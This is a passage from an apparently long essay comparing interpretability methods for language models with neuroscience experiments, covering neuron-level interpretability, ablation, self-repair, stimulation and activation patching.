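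*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict a line break in text of a fixed width, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains. It represents this count as a position on the curve, which winds through a few dimensions. Attention heads rotate the curve relative to a similar one for the line width, so that the two align when the line is nearly full.

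An SAE divides the counting curve into several features, each active for its own range of counts, much as each place cell in the brain fires when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. The features and the curve both fit the activity, but the curve gives a shorter description and explains why neighbouring features overlap. It may also partly explain why the features depend on dictionary size, since a larger dictionary can divide the same curve more finely.

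### Are the neurons already clean?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata renewed the case for single neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that researchers, himself included, had misread the standard evidence for superposition. The most famous polysemantic unit, in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* that the unit also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes inhibit it.

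This is a better description than "cats and cars", because it covers other images and implies which ones should not activate the unit. Still, a shape shared by the top images may only accompany whatever drives the unit, as the previous experiments on natural images showed. Plain V shapes, and cat faces edited to be rounder, would test the new label more directly. The essay may also have become more cautious about the V-shape label. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (Head Topics) reports that a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

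Cammarata attributes much of the remaining difficulty in interpreting InceptionV1 to its architecture. Almost no units in its last layer were easy to interpret, but he judges that 99–100% of them are easy to interpret after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. In smaller versions, he finds that units respond to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than to unrelated things.

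For language models, he proposes that most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the trained neuron, but its training history shows how the patterns are related.

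His most widely repeated figure comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and in this kind of model activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron with an unrelated job on each side can therefore count as two poles with one main job each. Counting poles is defensible because a negative activation reverses what the neuron adds to the residual stream, but it gives a higher figure than counting neurons would.

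"One main job" is also a broad category, because it allows for weak responses to related things. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one main job depends on how weak activations are treated and on what counts as one thing. It changes, for instance, if similar idioms in two languages count as two things rather than one. He warns against relying on the precise number, and says he included it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough one.

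Comparisons with older figures also need care. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied GPT-2 XL, not Qwen. The Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. This comparison is fairer because the model is the same, though the tools and the standard of interpretability have changed.

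Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The dispute is partly about words, because a broad enough label can cover almost any set of inputs. A more useful test is whether a short description predicts how a neuron will respond to new inputs.

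### The companion paper and later tests

Goodfire published such tests on 10 November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. They report that most neurons have either one mode (a group of similar computational roles) or one that matters far more than the others. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

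Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text is an easy comparison. A description like "Colorado" might pass this test and still fail to separate passages about Colorado from passages about Utah. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activity and replaced it with activity simulated from the description. Where the neuron had been strongly active, the replacement repaired 73% of the damage that their method could have repaired. AI agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token corpus.

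The model may need only a small share of its expert neurons at once, since setting the weakest 92.2% of their activations to zero raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. But this average can hide large increases on particular kinds of text, just as overall accuracy hid the bed unit's effect on youth hostels.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) checked whether this sparsity holds more widely by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep when allowed the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The model Goodfire tested needed 12% of its active neurons once the group included those that process every token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent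 selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. These results come from a blog post, and the group has not yet tested the 90% estimate.

Larger models may therefore have neurons that are easier to describe individually, but explaining any one prediction may require more of them. This is relevant to Nanda's other objection, reported in the Hindustan Times, that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could mean something quite different in combination with one for socks, and could even be part of a plan to take over the world.

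Other researchers have found more reasons to study neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features and don't require training a second network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases (the tool is John the Ripper). They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result concerns what a neuron contributes on a single occasion, so it doesn't show that each neuron has only one role.

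These findings don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the same models. Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Her view is partly a conjecture from toy models, but it fits the mathematics of rotation. Feed-forward neurons are natural units for describing a computation, but the stream has none, so researchers have to look for directions or curves in it.

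The best unit also depends on what the researcher wants to do with it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared single neurons with trained methods on safety tasks in open-weight models. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as the trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can combine information from many neurons.

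## What does removing a part show?

If a network uses a particular neuron, feature or brain area, removing it should change what the network does. Neurologists have reasoned this way since the nineteenth century, when Paul Broca traced a patient's loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. If a behaviour fails when a part is removed, the part was necessary for it, at least in that network and at that time. But a necessary part may not do any of the computation behind the behaviour. For example, a computer can't run a program without its power supply, even though the power supply does no computation.

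A single deficit may also arise because a damaged brain does worse at anything difficult. Suppose damage to one area impairs the recognition of faces but not of tools. Faces may just be harder to recognize. But if damage to a second area impairs the recognition of tools and not of faces, difficulty can't explain both results. This pattern, which neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, is good evidence that the two tasks depend on different parts, but not that either part is dedicated to its task. On the game chip, a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong and another whose loss stops only Pitfall would form a double dissociation, although neither transistor is dedicated to running that game.

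### What to put in the part's place

Researchers usually ablate a unit by replacing its activation with zero, its average (mean ablation) or its value on a random other input (resample ablation). Suppose unit A always outputs 5, and the next layer computes *x* + A − 5. Setting A to zero lowers every output by 5, even though A carries no information about the input. Mean and resample ablation leave A at 5, so they change nothing. Zero ablation therefore measures how much the network relies on a unit's usual level of activity, as well as on the information the unit carries.

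Now suppose unit B outputs +1 or −1 equally often, so its mean is 0, a value it never takes. If a later unit computes B², mean ablation changes the result from 1 to 0, while resampling leaves it at 1. If the output is simply B, resampling gives the wrong sign half the time, for an average squared error of 2, compared with 1 for mean ablation.

One can also remove only an attention head's ability to weight some tokens more than others. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how language models recover from corrupted inputs, makes each ablated head attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones, so the head still passes on information, but only as a plain average. The experiment ablates four, six or all eight heads of a layer and tries three random subsets of each size, though there are 70 possible subsets of four heads.

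The choice of replacement can also affect parts of the model that nobody meant to touch. Before a transformer computes its final scores for the possible next tokens, it divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so *S* falls to *S*′ and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect on the correct token's score:

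change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's own contribution

Suppose the original score is 10 and the head contributed 0.5 of it. If ablation removes that contribution and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.06, the score rises by 0.07, so a helpful head looks harmful. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. The ratio exceeded 1 on about 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They suggest either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

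Neuroscientists are mostly limited to something close to zero ablation. For example, the drug muscimol mimics an inhibitory transmitter and silences cells near the injection for some hours, but spares fibres passing through the area. Destroying tissue with an electric current permanently damages both the cells and the fibres.

### A null result in the parietal cortex

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) looked like a place where the brain makes decisions. When a monkey judges which way a pattern is moving and answers by looking at one of two targets, the firing of many LIP neurons ramps up or down. It ramps faster when the motion is stronger, as one would expect of neurons that add up evidence.

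In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded 200 neurons in LIP and 157 in the motion area MT (V5) during this task. They measured each neuron's choice probability, which is how well its firing predicts which of two choices the monkey makes when the stimulus is the same. A value of 0.5 means firing and choice are unrelated. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT.

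They then silenced each area with muscimol, and the results reversed. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% (six sessions). Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7% (21 sessions), which was statistically indistinguishable from no change, and the monkeys showed no new bias towards either target.

Katz and colleagues checked that the inactivation had worked, because a null result would mean little if it hadn't. Recordings from electrodes a millimetre from the injection confirmed that the neurons had gone quiet. When the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, silencing LIP also made them less likely to choose the one on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere, which is the side that hemisphere mainly handles. To test whether the other hemisphere was compensating, the researchers ran six more sessions with both targets on the affected side, and again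 found no clear effect. Performance also did not change within or across sessions in a way that suggested compensation.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find compensation. They mapped LIP in four monkeys, inactivated about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier study, and analyzed the first 100 trials separately. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two flashes came first. After the inactivation, all four chose the target on the affected side less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were correct on only about 60% of trials when that target was the right answer, compared with 80–100% when the other target was.

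The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by the 500th. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. The neurons had not recovered, though. At the end of a session, two of the monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side, so they had compensated in the practised task but not in general.

Averaging over a long session would dilute a bias like this, but that can't fully explain the earlier null result, because Katz and colleagues looked for changes over time. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough of LIP working to allow faster compensation. They also think that the conspicuous motion in the earlier task gave the monkeys less need to accumulate evidence.

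The later study makes it hard to argue that LIP plays no part in these decisions, but it doesn't establish that LIP adds up the evidence. The main deficit was a bias against one side, and the effects on sensitivity were inconsistent. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both answers, so inactivating LIP in one hemisphere should produce a bias. That is reasonable, but impaired attention to one side of space could produce the same bias.

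It is also unclear which areas compensate. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes a scanning experiment in which researchers silenced LIP in one hemisphere. When monkeys still chose a target on the affected side, several frontal, parietal and temporal areas in both hemispheres were more active. These areas may have compensated for the loss of LIP, but their activity alone doesn't show that they did.

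A null result therefore shows only that the network could do this task without the portion that was removed, after whatever time it had to adjust. The part may still contribute to the task when it is intact.

### Two parts that can do the same job

Compensation isn't the only reason for a null result. Suppose a network's output is max(*a*, *b*), and on some input *a* = *b* = 1. Removing a part means setting it to zero. The table compares this network with one that computes min(*a*, *b*), which needs both parts:

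| Output | Both intact | *a* removed | *b* removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(*a*, *b*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(*a*, *b*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, removing either part costs nothing and removing both costs everything, so testing one part at a time would make both look unimportant. (Such redundancy also lets several rival explanations fit the same behaviour.)

Shapley values, which Fakhar and Hilgetag used on their game-playing network, correct this mistake. Starting from nothing and adding *a* first, *a* raises the output by 1 and *b* then adds 0. In the other order, *b* gets the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each part ½. But the Shapley values for min(*a*, *b*) are also ½ and ½, because there the second part to arrive always gets the credit. The values share out the total correctly and hide whether the parts are substitutes or partners. The difference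 is visible in

interaction = output with both − output with *a* only − output with *b* only + output with neither

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the maximum and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the minimum.

Some pairs of brain areas behave much like the maximum of two numbers, in that either one can make up for the loss of the other. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, monkeys recover their eye movements after permanently losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, but have lasting deficits after losing both.

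Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, silenced one or both sides of the premotor cortex in mice to work out how the two sides are connected. The mice had to remember for a short delay which movement to make, and activity on both sides reflected the plan. When the researchers briefly silenced one side with light, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both, the difference between the patterns for different movements did not come back.

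The other hemisphere must therefore have kept the plan during one-sided silencing and then restored it to the silenced side. The researchers also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could hold a plan on its own. So the two halves are partly redundant modules that correct each other. One-sided silencing alone might have suggested that the plan was stored outside the premotor cortex, and two-sided silencing alone that the mice needed both halves.

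The same approach can show which part has taken over after damage. Sato reports in *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* that silencing a frontal area on one side impaired mice's eye movements on the first day, but much less after several days of repeated silencing. Silencing both sides then abolished the recovered movements. This is stronger evidence of a takeover than a scan would give, because it shows that the recovery depended on the other side.

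### A positive result in birdsong

A deficit can also be misleading. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats keep this skill after permanent lesions of the motor cortex, yet injecting the drug muscimol into a much smaller part of that cortex severely disrupted the skill. One rat lost the skill under the drug but performed normally ten days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex.

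The researchers found the reason by studying zebra finches. A small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which generates the timing of the bird's song. Five birds had Nif destroyed on both sides. When they resumed singing two days later, their songs were much the same as before. Five others received muscimol in Nif and sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without a working HVC. The same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

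To find out what happened during the two silent days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, HVC's resting activity dropped at once, then recovered over several hours. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day. Relearning can't explain the recovery in the rats or in the birds with two-sided lesions, because they hadn't practised in the meantime.

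The researchers suggest that HVC neurons adjusted their own excitability. In their simulation, each group of neurons triggers the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons fail to reach their firing threshold, and gradually lowering the thresholds restores the sequence. The model predicted that songs would at first be slower and break off early, which matched the birds' songs.

Otchy and colleagues call an area instructive if it contributes information or computation that a behaviour needs, and permissive if the behaviour only needs the area to be active. By this definition, Nif is permissive for an adult's song. A deficit after sudden silencing shows that the behaviour depended on the part's activity at that moment, but the part could have been either instructive or permissive. Recording downstream, as Otchy and colleagues did in HVC, can help to distinguish the two.

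Not every sudden disturbance has such effects. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200-millisecond light pulses that targeted Nif's connections to HVC left the song unchanged in four birds.

Permanent lesions aren't a reliable standard either, because the brain that recovers may not work as it did before. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds in which researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The song was badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became highly similar to the original, but some of HVC's activity remained abnormal. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations have different effects. He pointed out that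 the brain operates on several timescales, so any one manipulation may show only part of how it works.

Ablation in an artificial network is always sudden. The weights stay fixed, so the rest of the network can't readjust over the following days. To imitate a permanent lesion, a researcher would have to retrain the model without the part, which would change the other parts too.

### Self-repair in language models

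Language models compensate for missing parts within a single run. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, where the model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) found "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated these heads, "backup" heads in later layers took over much of the copying. The backup heads may not be just a reserve, since Rushing and Nanda note that they also move names in ordinary text. Perhaps an earlier head has usually copied the name already, so the backups add little.

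Some of the repair happens without another part taking over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads that normally lower the score of a name the model is already predicting. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress, so they lower the score less. This accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the task, while the backup heads worked by a different mechanism.

Tom McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that later layers also compensate when a whole attention layer is removed, and called this the hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so might be expected to produce backups.

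Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text, in models from several families. For each attention head, they calculated how much it directly adds to the score of the correct next token, and compared this with what happened when they replaced the head's output:

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even improved the prediction.

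The normalisation step described earlier offset roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, though Rushing and Nanda warn against taking this figure too precisely. Another mechanism resembles copy suppression. Suppose an early head adds *x* to a token's score, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3*x*. The formula counts the other 0.7*x* as self-repair, but no other component has taken over the head's job, and the 0.3*x* drop correctly measures how much the head raised the score overall.

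These neurons are hard to list in advance. For one head, Rushing and Nanda selected the tokens with the most self-repair and recorded, for each one, the ten neurons in the last layer that contributed most to it. No neuron was in the top ten for more than 16% of those tokens.

They speculate that models have so much spare capacity because each layer may refine a draft of the answer held in the current state, so that a later head does whatever an earlier one has left undone. This fits the backup heads, but later heads don't seem to compensate for the removal of heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence.

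Incomplete self-repair matters less to researchers who only want to know which heads are important. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so underestimating their importance by a third rarely changes which heads they identify. It can change whether a borderline head counts as important, and on a narrow set of prompts the repair may be complete enough to hide an important head.

### Finding a fact and changing it

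In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. They located facts with causal tracing, which restores a part's activity instead of removing it, as ablation does. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", adds noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restores the original activity in one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, the layer seems to hold the fact.

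Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of a single layer to make the model give a different answer, and repeated this for many facts and layers. The tracing results barely helped predict where an edit would succeed. Some layers were better to edit than others, largely regardless of where tracing had located the fact. The researchers also tried several other kinds of edit, and found a weak relationship between tracing results and success only for the kind that most resembled tracing.

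The residual stream makes this less surprising. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the score for "Paris" and layer 9 adds nothing relevant. If we edit layer 9 so that it adds 5 to the score for "Rome", the answer will change, although layer 9 never stored the fact. So a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. It is also poor evidence that the edit removed the fact, because layer 5 still adds 3 to "Paris".

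## Do imposed activity patterns show how a network normally works?

Instead of removing part of a network, researchers can impose activity on it by stimulating neurons or overwriting a model's activations. If the network then behaves as though some variable had changed, this doesn't show that the imposed activity is how it normally represents that variable. The network may never produce such activity by itself, in which case the behaviour may come from connections that do nothing in ordinary operation.

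The activity of *n* units at one moment corresponds to a point in an *n*-dimensional space, with one dimension per unit. The activity manifold is the set of points that occur in the network's normal operation. It usually fills only a small part of the space, because shared inputs and connections make units vary together. In a network of two units that always have equal activations, for example, the manifold lies on the line *h*₁ = *h*₂, and raising one unit alone moves the activity off it. Researchers have to estimate the manifold from particular tasks or inputs, so "normal operation" means operation under those tasks or inputs.

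### Stimulating a brain

In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) compare neurons to the atoms of a clock. A Martian who could move every atom separately would learn little by moving them at random. It would learn more by turning a whole cogwheel, which keeps the wheel's atoms in their relative positions. The equivalent in a brain is to change the activity of a group of neurons while preserving the way they normally vary together.

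Optogenetic stimulation seldom keeps activity within the manifold of patterns a network normally produces, because a flash of light drives many cells at once, whatever each was about to do. Random patterns of stimulation would also mostly push activity off the manifold. If the manifold is a flat space of *k* dimensions among *n* neurons, then on average only *k*/*n* of the squared length of a random push lies within it, or 11% for 10 dimensions and 90 neurons.

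When stimulating a brain area doesn't change behaviour, the result is hard to interpret. Jazayeri and Afraz give three possible reasons: the area may be irrelevant, the stimulation may have involved too few neurons to control the behaviour, or it may have activated the right neurons in the wrong pattern. The third possibility weakens even a double dissociation. Stimulating one cell type with light may leave a behaviour unchanged only because the light doesn't reproduce what those cells do during that behaviour.

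However, no intervention on part of a network can be natural in every respect. Suppose three neurons always fire at the same rate. Driving the first two equally preserves the relation between them but breaks their relation to the third. This is unavoidable, because an experiment that changed all three together couldn't isolate the effect of the first two. Jazayeri and Afraz therefore ask only that the pattern be natural for the group under study.

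### What monkeys can learn to produce

In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) tested whether the manifold limits what the network can do or is only a statistical summary of what the animal was doing. Two monkeys moved a cursor by changing the activity recorded by 85 to 91 electrodes in their motor cortex. Software summarised this activity as the strengths of ten shared patterns and converted those strengths into the cursor's velocity.

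The researchers then changed the software in one of two ways. In one version, the ten patterns stayed the same but moved the cursor differently, so the monkey could succeed by reusing familiar patterns. In the other, the electrodes contributed differently to the patterns, so the monkey had to produce new combinations of activity. Both changes disrupted control at first. Over several hundred trials, the monkeys regained good control in the first version (42 sessions) but stayed impaired in the second (54 sessions). When the original software returned, their control was briefly worse after the first version but not after the second, which suggests that they had learned something in the first version that they now had to undo.

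Sadtler and colleagues matched the two versions for initial difficulty and for how much individual neurons' preferred directions would have to change, so neither factor explains the difference. It seems that a network can't easily leave its manifold within a few hours. Several days of practice might change this.

The order of the patterns also matters. Emily Oby and colleagues (2025) prompted monkeys to run a natural sequence of motor-cortex activity backwards. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the animals could not do it, even with visual feedback and a reward. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, infers that the way activity unfolds over time can't change rapidly, and may both reflect and constrain the brain's computations. Stimulation that imposes only familiar patterns can therefore still be unnatural if it imposes them in an order or at a speed that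 the circuit doesn't produce.

It is less clear how strict these limits are. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* reports that two people using a similar interface could easily hold their motor-cortex activity steady when a long movement required it, whereas activity in a circuit that simply ran through its own sequence would have kept changing. The manifold's small size may also partly result from the experiments. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* points out that most laboratory tasks are simple, which may limit the variety of activity researchers see.

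In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) used light and electric current to impose activity on monkeys' motor cortex during reaches. The stimulation altered a reach only to the extent that it changed activity within the few dimensions that the task normally used. So an experimenter could disturb the motor cortex considerably, see no change in the movement, and wrongly conclude that the area doesn't control it.

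### Aiming for natural states

Experimenters can sometimes keep activity close to its natural states by choosing carefully which cells to stimulate. Neighbouring neurons in the motion area MT prefer similar directions, so even a crude electrode drives cells that normally fire together. In a rat experiment that Jazayeri and Afraz describe, stimulating the auditory cortex broadly made the animals worse at judging sounds. Stimulating only the cells that project to the striatum, a deeper structure, biased the rats' choices in the direction expected from the cells' preferred frequencies.

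A more ambitious approach is to fit a model of the circuit's dynamics and then test its predictions by stimulation. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd et al., 2024) did this in mice. The researchers fitted their model to recordings of neurons made while a mouse watched others fight. The model contained a line attractor, which is a row of states in which activity tends to stay wherever an input has pushed it. Such a circuit can add up inputs over time. Suppose one dimension of activity, *x*₁, keeps 95% of its value between pulses and another, *x*₂, keeps only 20%. Three pulses of size 1 bring *x*₁ to 2.85 but *x*₂ to only 1.24.

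The researchers stimulated neurons associated with *x*₁ while no other mice were present. Each pulse pushed activity along the line, where it settled at a higher point than before, until the effect levelled off after the third pulse. Stimulating *x*₂ neurons produced only brief responses. This is good evidence for the attractor, because the model had already predicted which neurons would accumulate input. But the plot of this movement is a projection onto two dimensions, and the pulses may have produced unnatural activity in the others.

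Another way to find a natural pattern is to mark the neurons that were active during an experience and reactivate them later. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, mice learned to avoid a place where they received shocks. When the marked neurons were stimulated, the mice showed the same avoidance in an environment where they had never been shocked. But the light used for stimulation activates all the marked neurons together, so it presumably doesn't reproduce the timing of the original activity. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes stimulation with natural patterns in both space and time as an emerging challenge.

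### Activation patching

Interpretability researchers can control activations exactly, and activation patching uses values that a component really had on another input. The usual procedure starts with two similar prompts, such as "The capital of France is" (the clean prompt) and "The capital of Italy is" (the corrupted one). The researcher measures how strongly the model favours the clean answer:

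*m* = score for "Paris" − score for "Rome"

Suppose *m* is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. The researcher saves the activations from the clean run, then repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation replaced by its clean value. If *m* rises to 1, the normalised effect is

(*m*_patched − *m*_corrupted) / (*m*_clean − *m*_corrupted) = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5

so the component restores half the difference between the two runs. This direction of patching is called denoising. Noising goes the other way, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how much of the difference disappears. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient.

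Corrupting a part of a network and restoring it can give opposite results. In a redundant network that outputs max(*a*, *b*), corrupting one part changes nothing, but if both parts are corrupted, restoring one brings back the full output. In a network that outputs min(*a*, *b*), corrupting one part changes the output, but if both are corrupted, restoring one has no effect. Researchers who use only one of these tests will therefore miss either the redundant parts or the parts that work only together.

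### Distributed alignment search

Patching whole units is a poor test if a variable is spread across many of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead looks for directions in the activity that correspond to a variable in a proposed algorithm. Suppose we hypothesize that a model adds three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* by first computing *s* = *a* + *b* and then adding *c*. DAS learns an invertible matrix *A* that converts the activity **h** into new coordinates **z** = *A***h**, a few of which are supposed to represent *s*.

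To test this, the researcher takes a target input, say 1 + 2 + 3, and a source input, say 4 + 5 + 6. They replace the *s* coordinates of the target with those of the source, convert the result back into ordinary activations and let the model continue. The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12, which is the correct answer to neither problem. Training adjusts *A* to make such predictions come true, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tries new pairs of inputs and reports

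interchange-intervention accuracy = interventions that give the predicted answer / all interventions

This is a demanding test of the algorithm, because a probe could find *s* in activity that doesn't affect the output, but changing that activity wouldn't produce 12. Passing the test shows that the chosen coordinates can control the output in the predicted way. However, training selects *A* for exactly this result, whether or not the patched states resemble natural ones.

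### Most patches can leave the manifold

Mixing two natural states can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Now let the next layer contain the unit

ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.5)

On the disc, *h*₁ + *h*₂ is never greater than √2, or about 1.41, so this unit is silent in every natural state. After the patch, its activation is 0.5. If the unit happens to push the output towards the answer the researcher expected, the patch will look successful even though the network never uses this pathway. If source and target states were drawn uniformly from the disc, about 9% of patches would produce a state outside it.

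Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching coordinates can take a network off almost any manifold of natural states. If patching never left the manifold, one could start from a natural state and replace its coordinates one at a time with values from other natural states, so the manifold would have to contain every combination of naturally occurring values. Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. So some patch will be unnatural whenever one unit's activation limits what another's can be, as happens throughout a trained network.

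They also measured the problem in language models for three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and a version of DAS. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, intervened activity was farther from natural activity than two sets of natural activity were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, since a patched state can differ from every natural one in ways that don't matter.

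### Harmless and harmful departures

If the next layer uses only the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂, adding 1 to *h*₁ and subtracting 1 from *h*₂ does not affect that layer, however unnatural the new state is. Such changes lie in the layer's null space, and Grant and colleagues consider them harmless to many claims. This change is harmless to a claim about the sum, but it could mislead someone who wants to know how much *h*₁ contributes.

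They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, as in the disc example. In a small network they constructed, states of class A produce a positive score and states of class B produce a score of zero. They added the average difference between the classes to two class B states. Both then scored as class A, as a researcher would hope, but one did so only through a unit that is inactive for every natural state of either class.

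Grant and colleagues suggest checking the altered states by moving each to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. In their example, neither altered state then scores as class A, but I don't think this settles which pathway was responsible. Both states move to the midpoint between the two natural A states, which scores zero and is not necessarily a natural state itself. The check therefore also cancels the change that worked through an ordinary unit.

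An intervention may also have effects that appear only in contexts the researcher didn't test. In an extended version of the network, the same altered state gives answer A when a separate context signal is weak, but a third answer, C, when the signal is 0.8. No natural state would produce C at that level. A researcher who tested the intervention only with weak signals would have thought it safe, and it is impossible to test every context in a large model.

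### An argument about illusions

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda had described a related problem in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* A simple example has one input, *x*, and three hidden units:

**h** = (*x*, 0, *x*)

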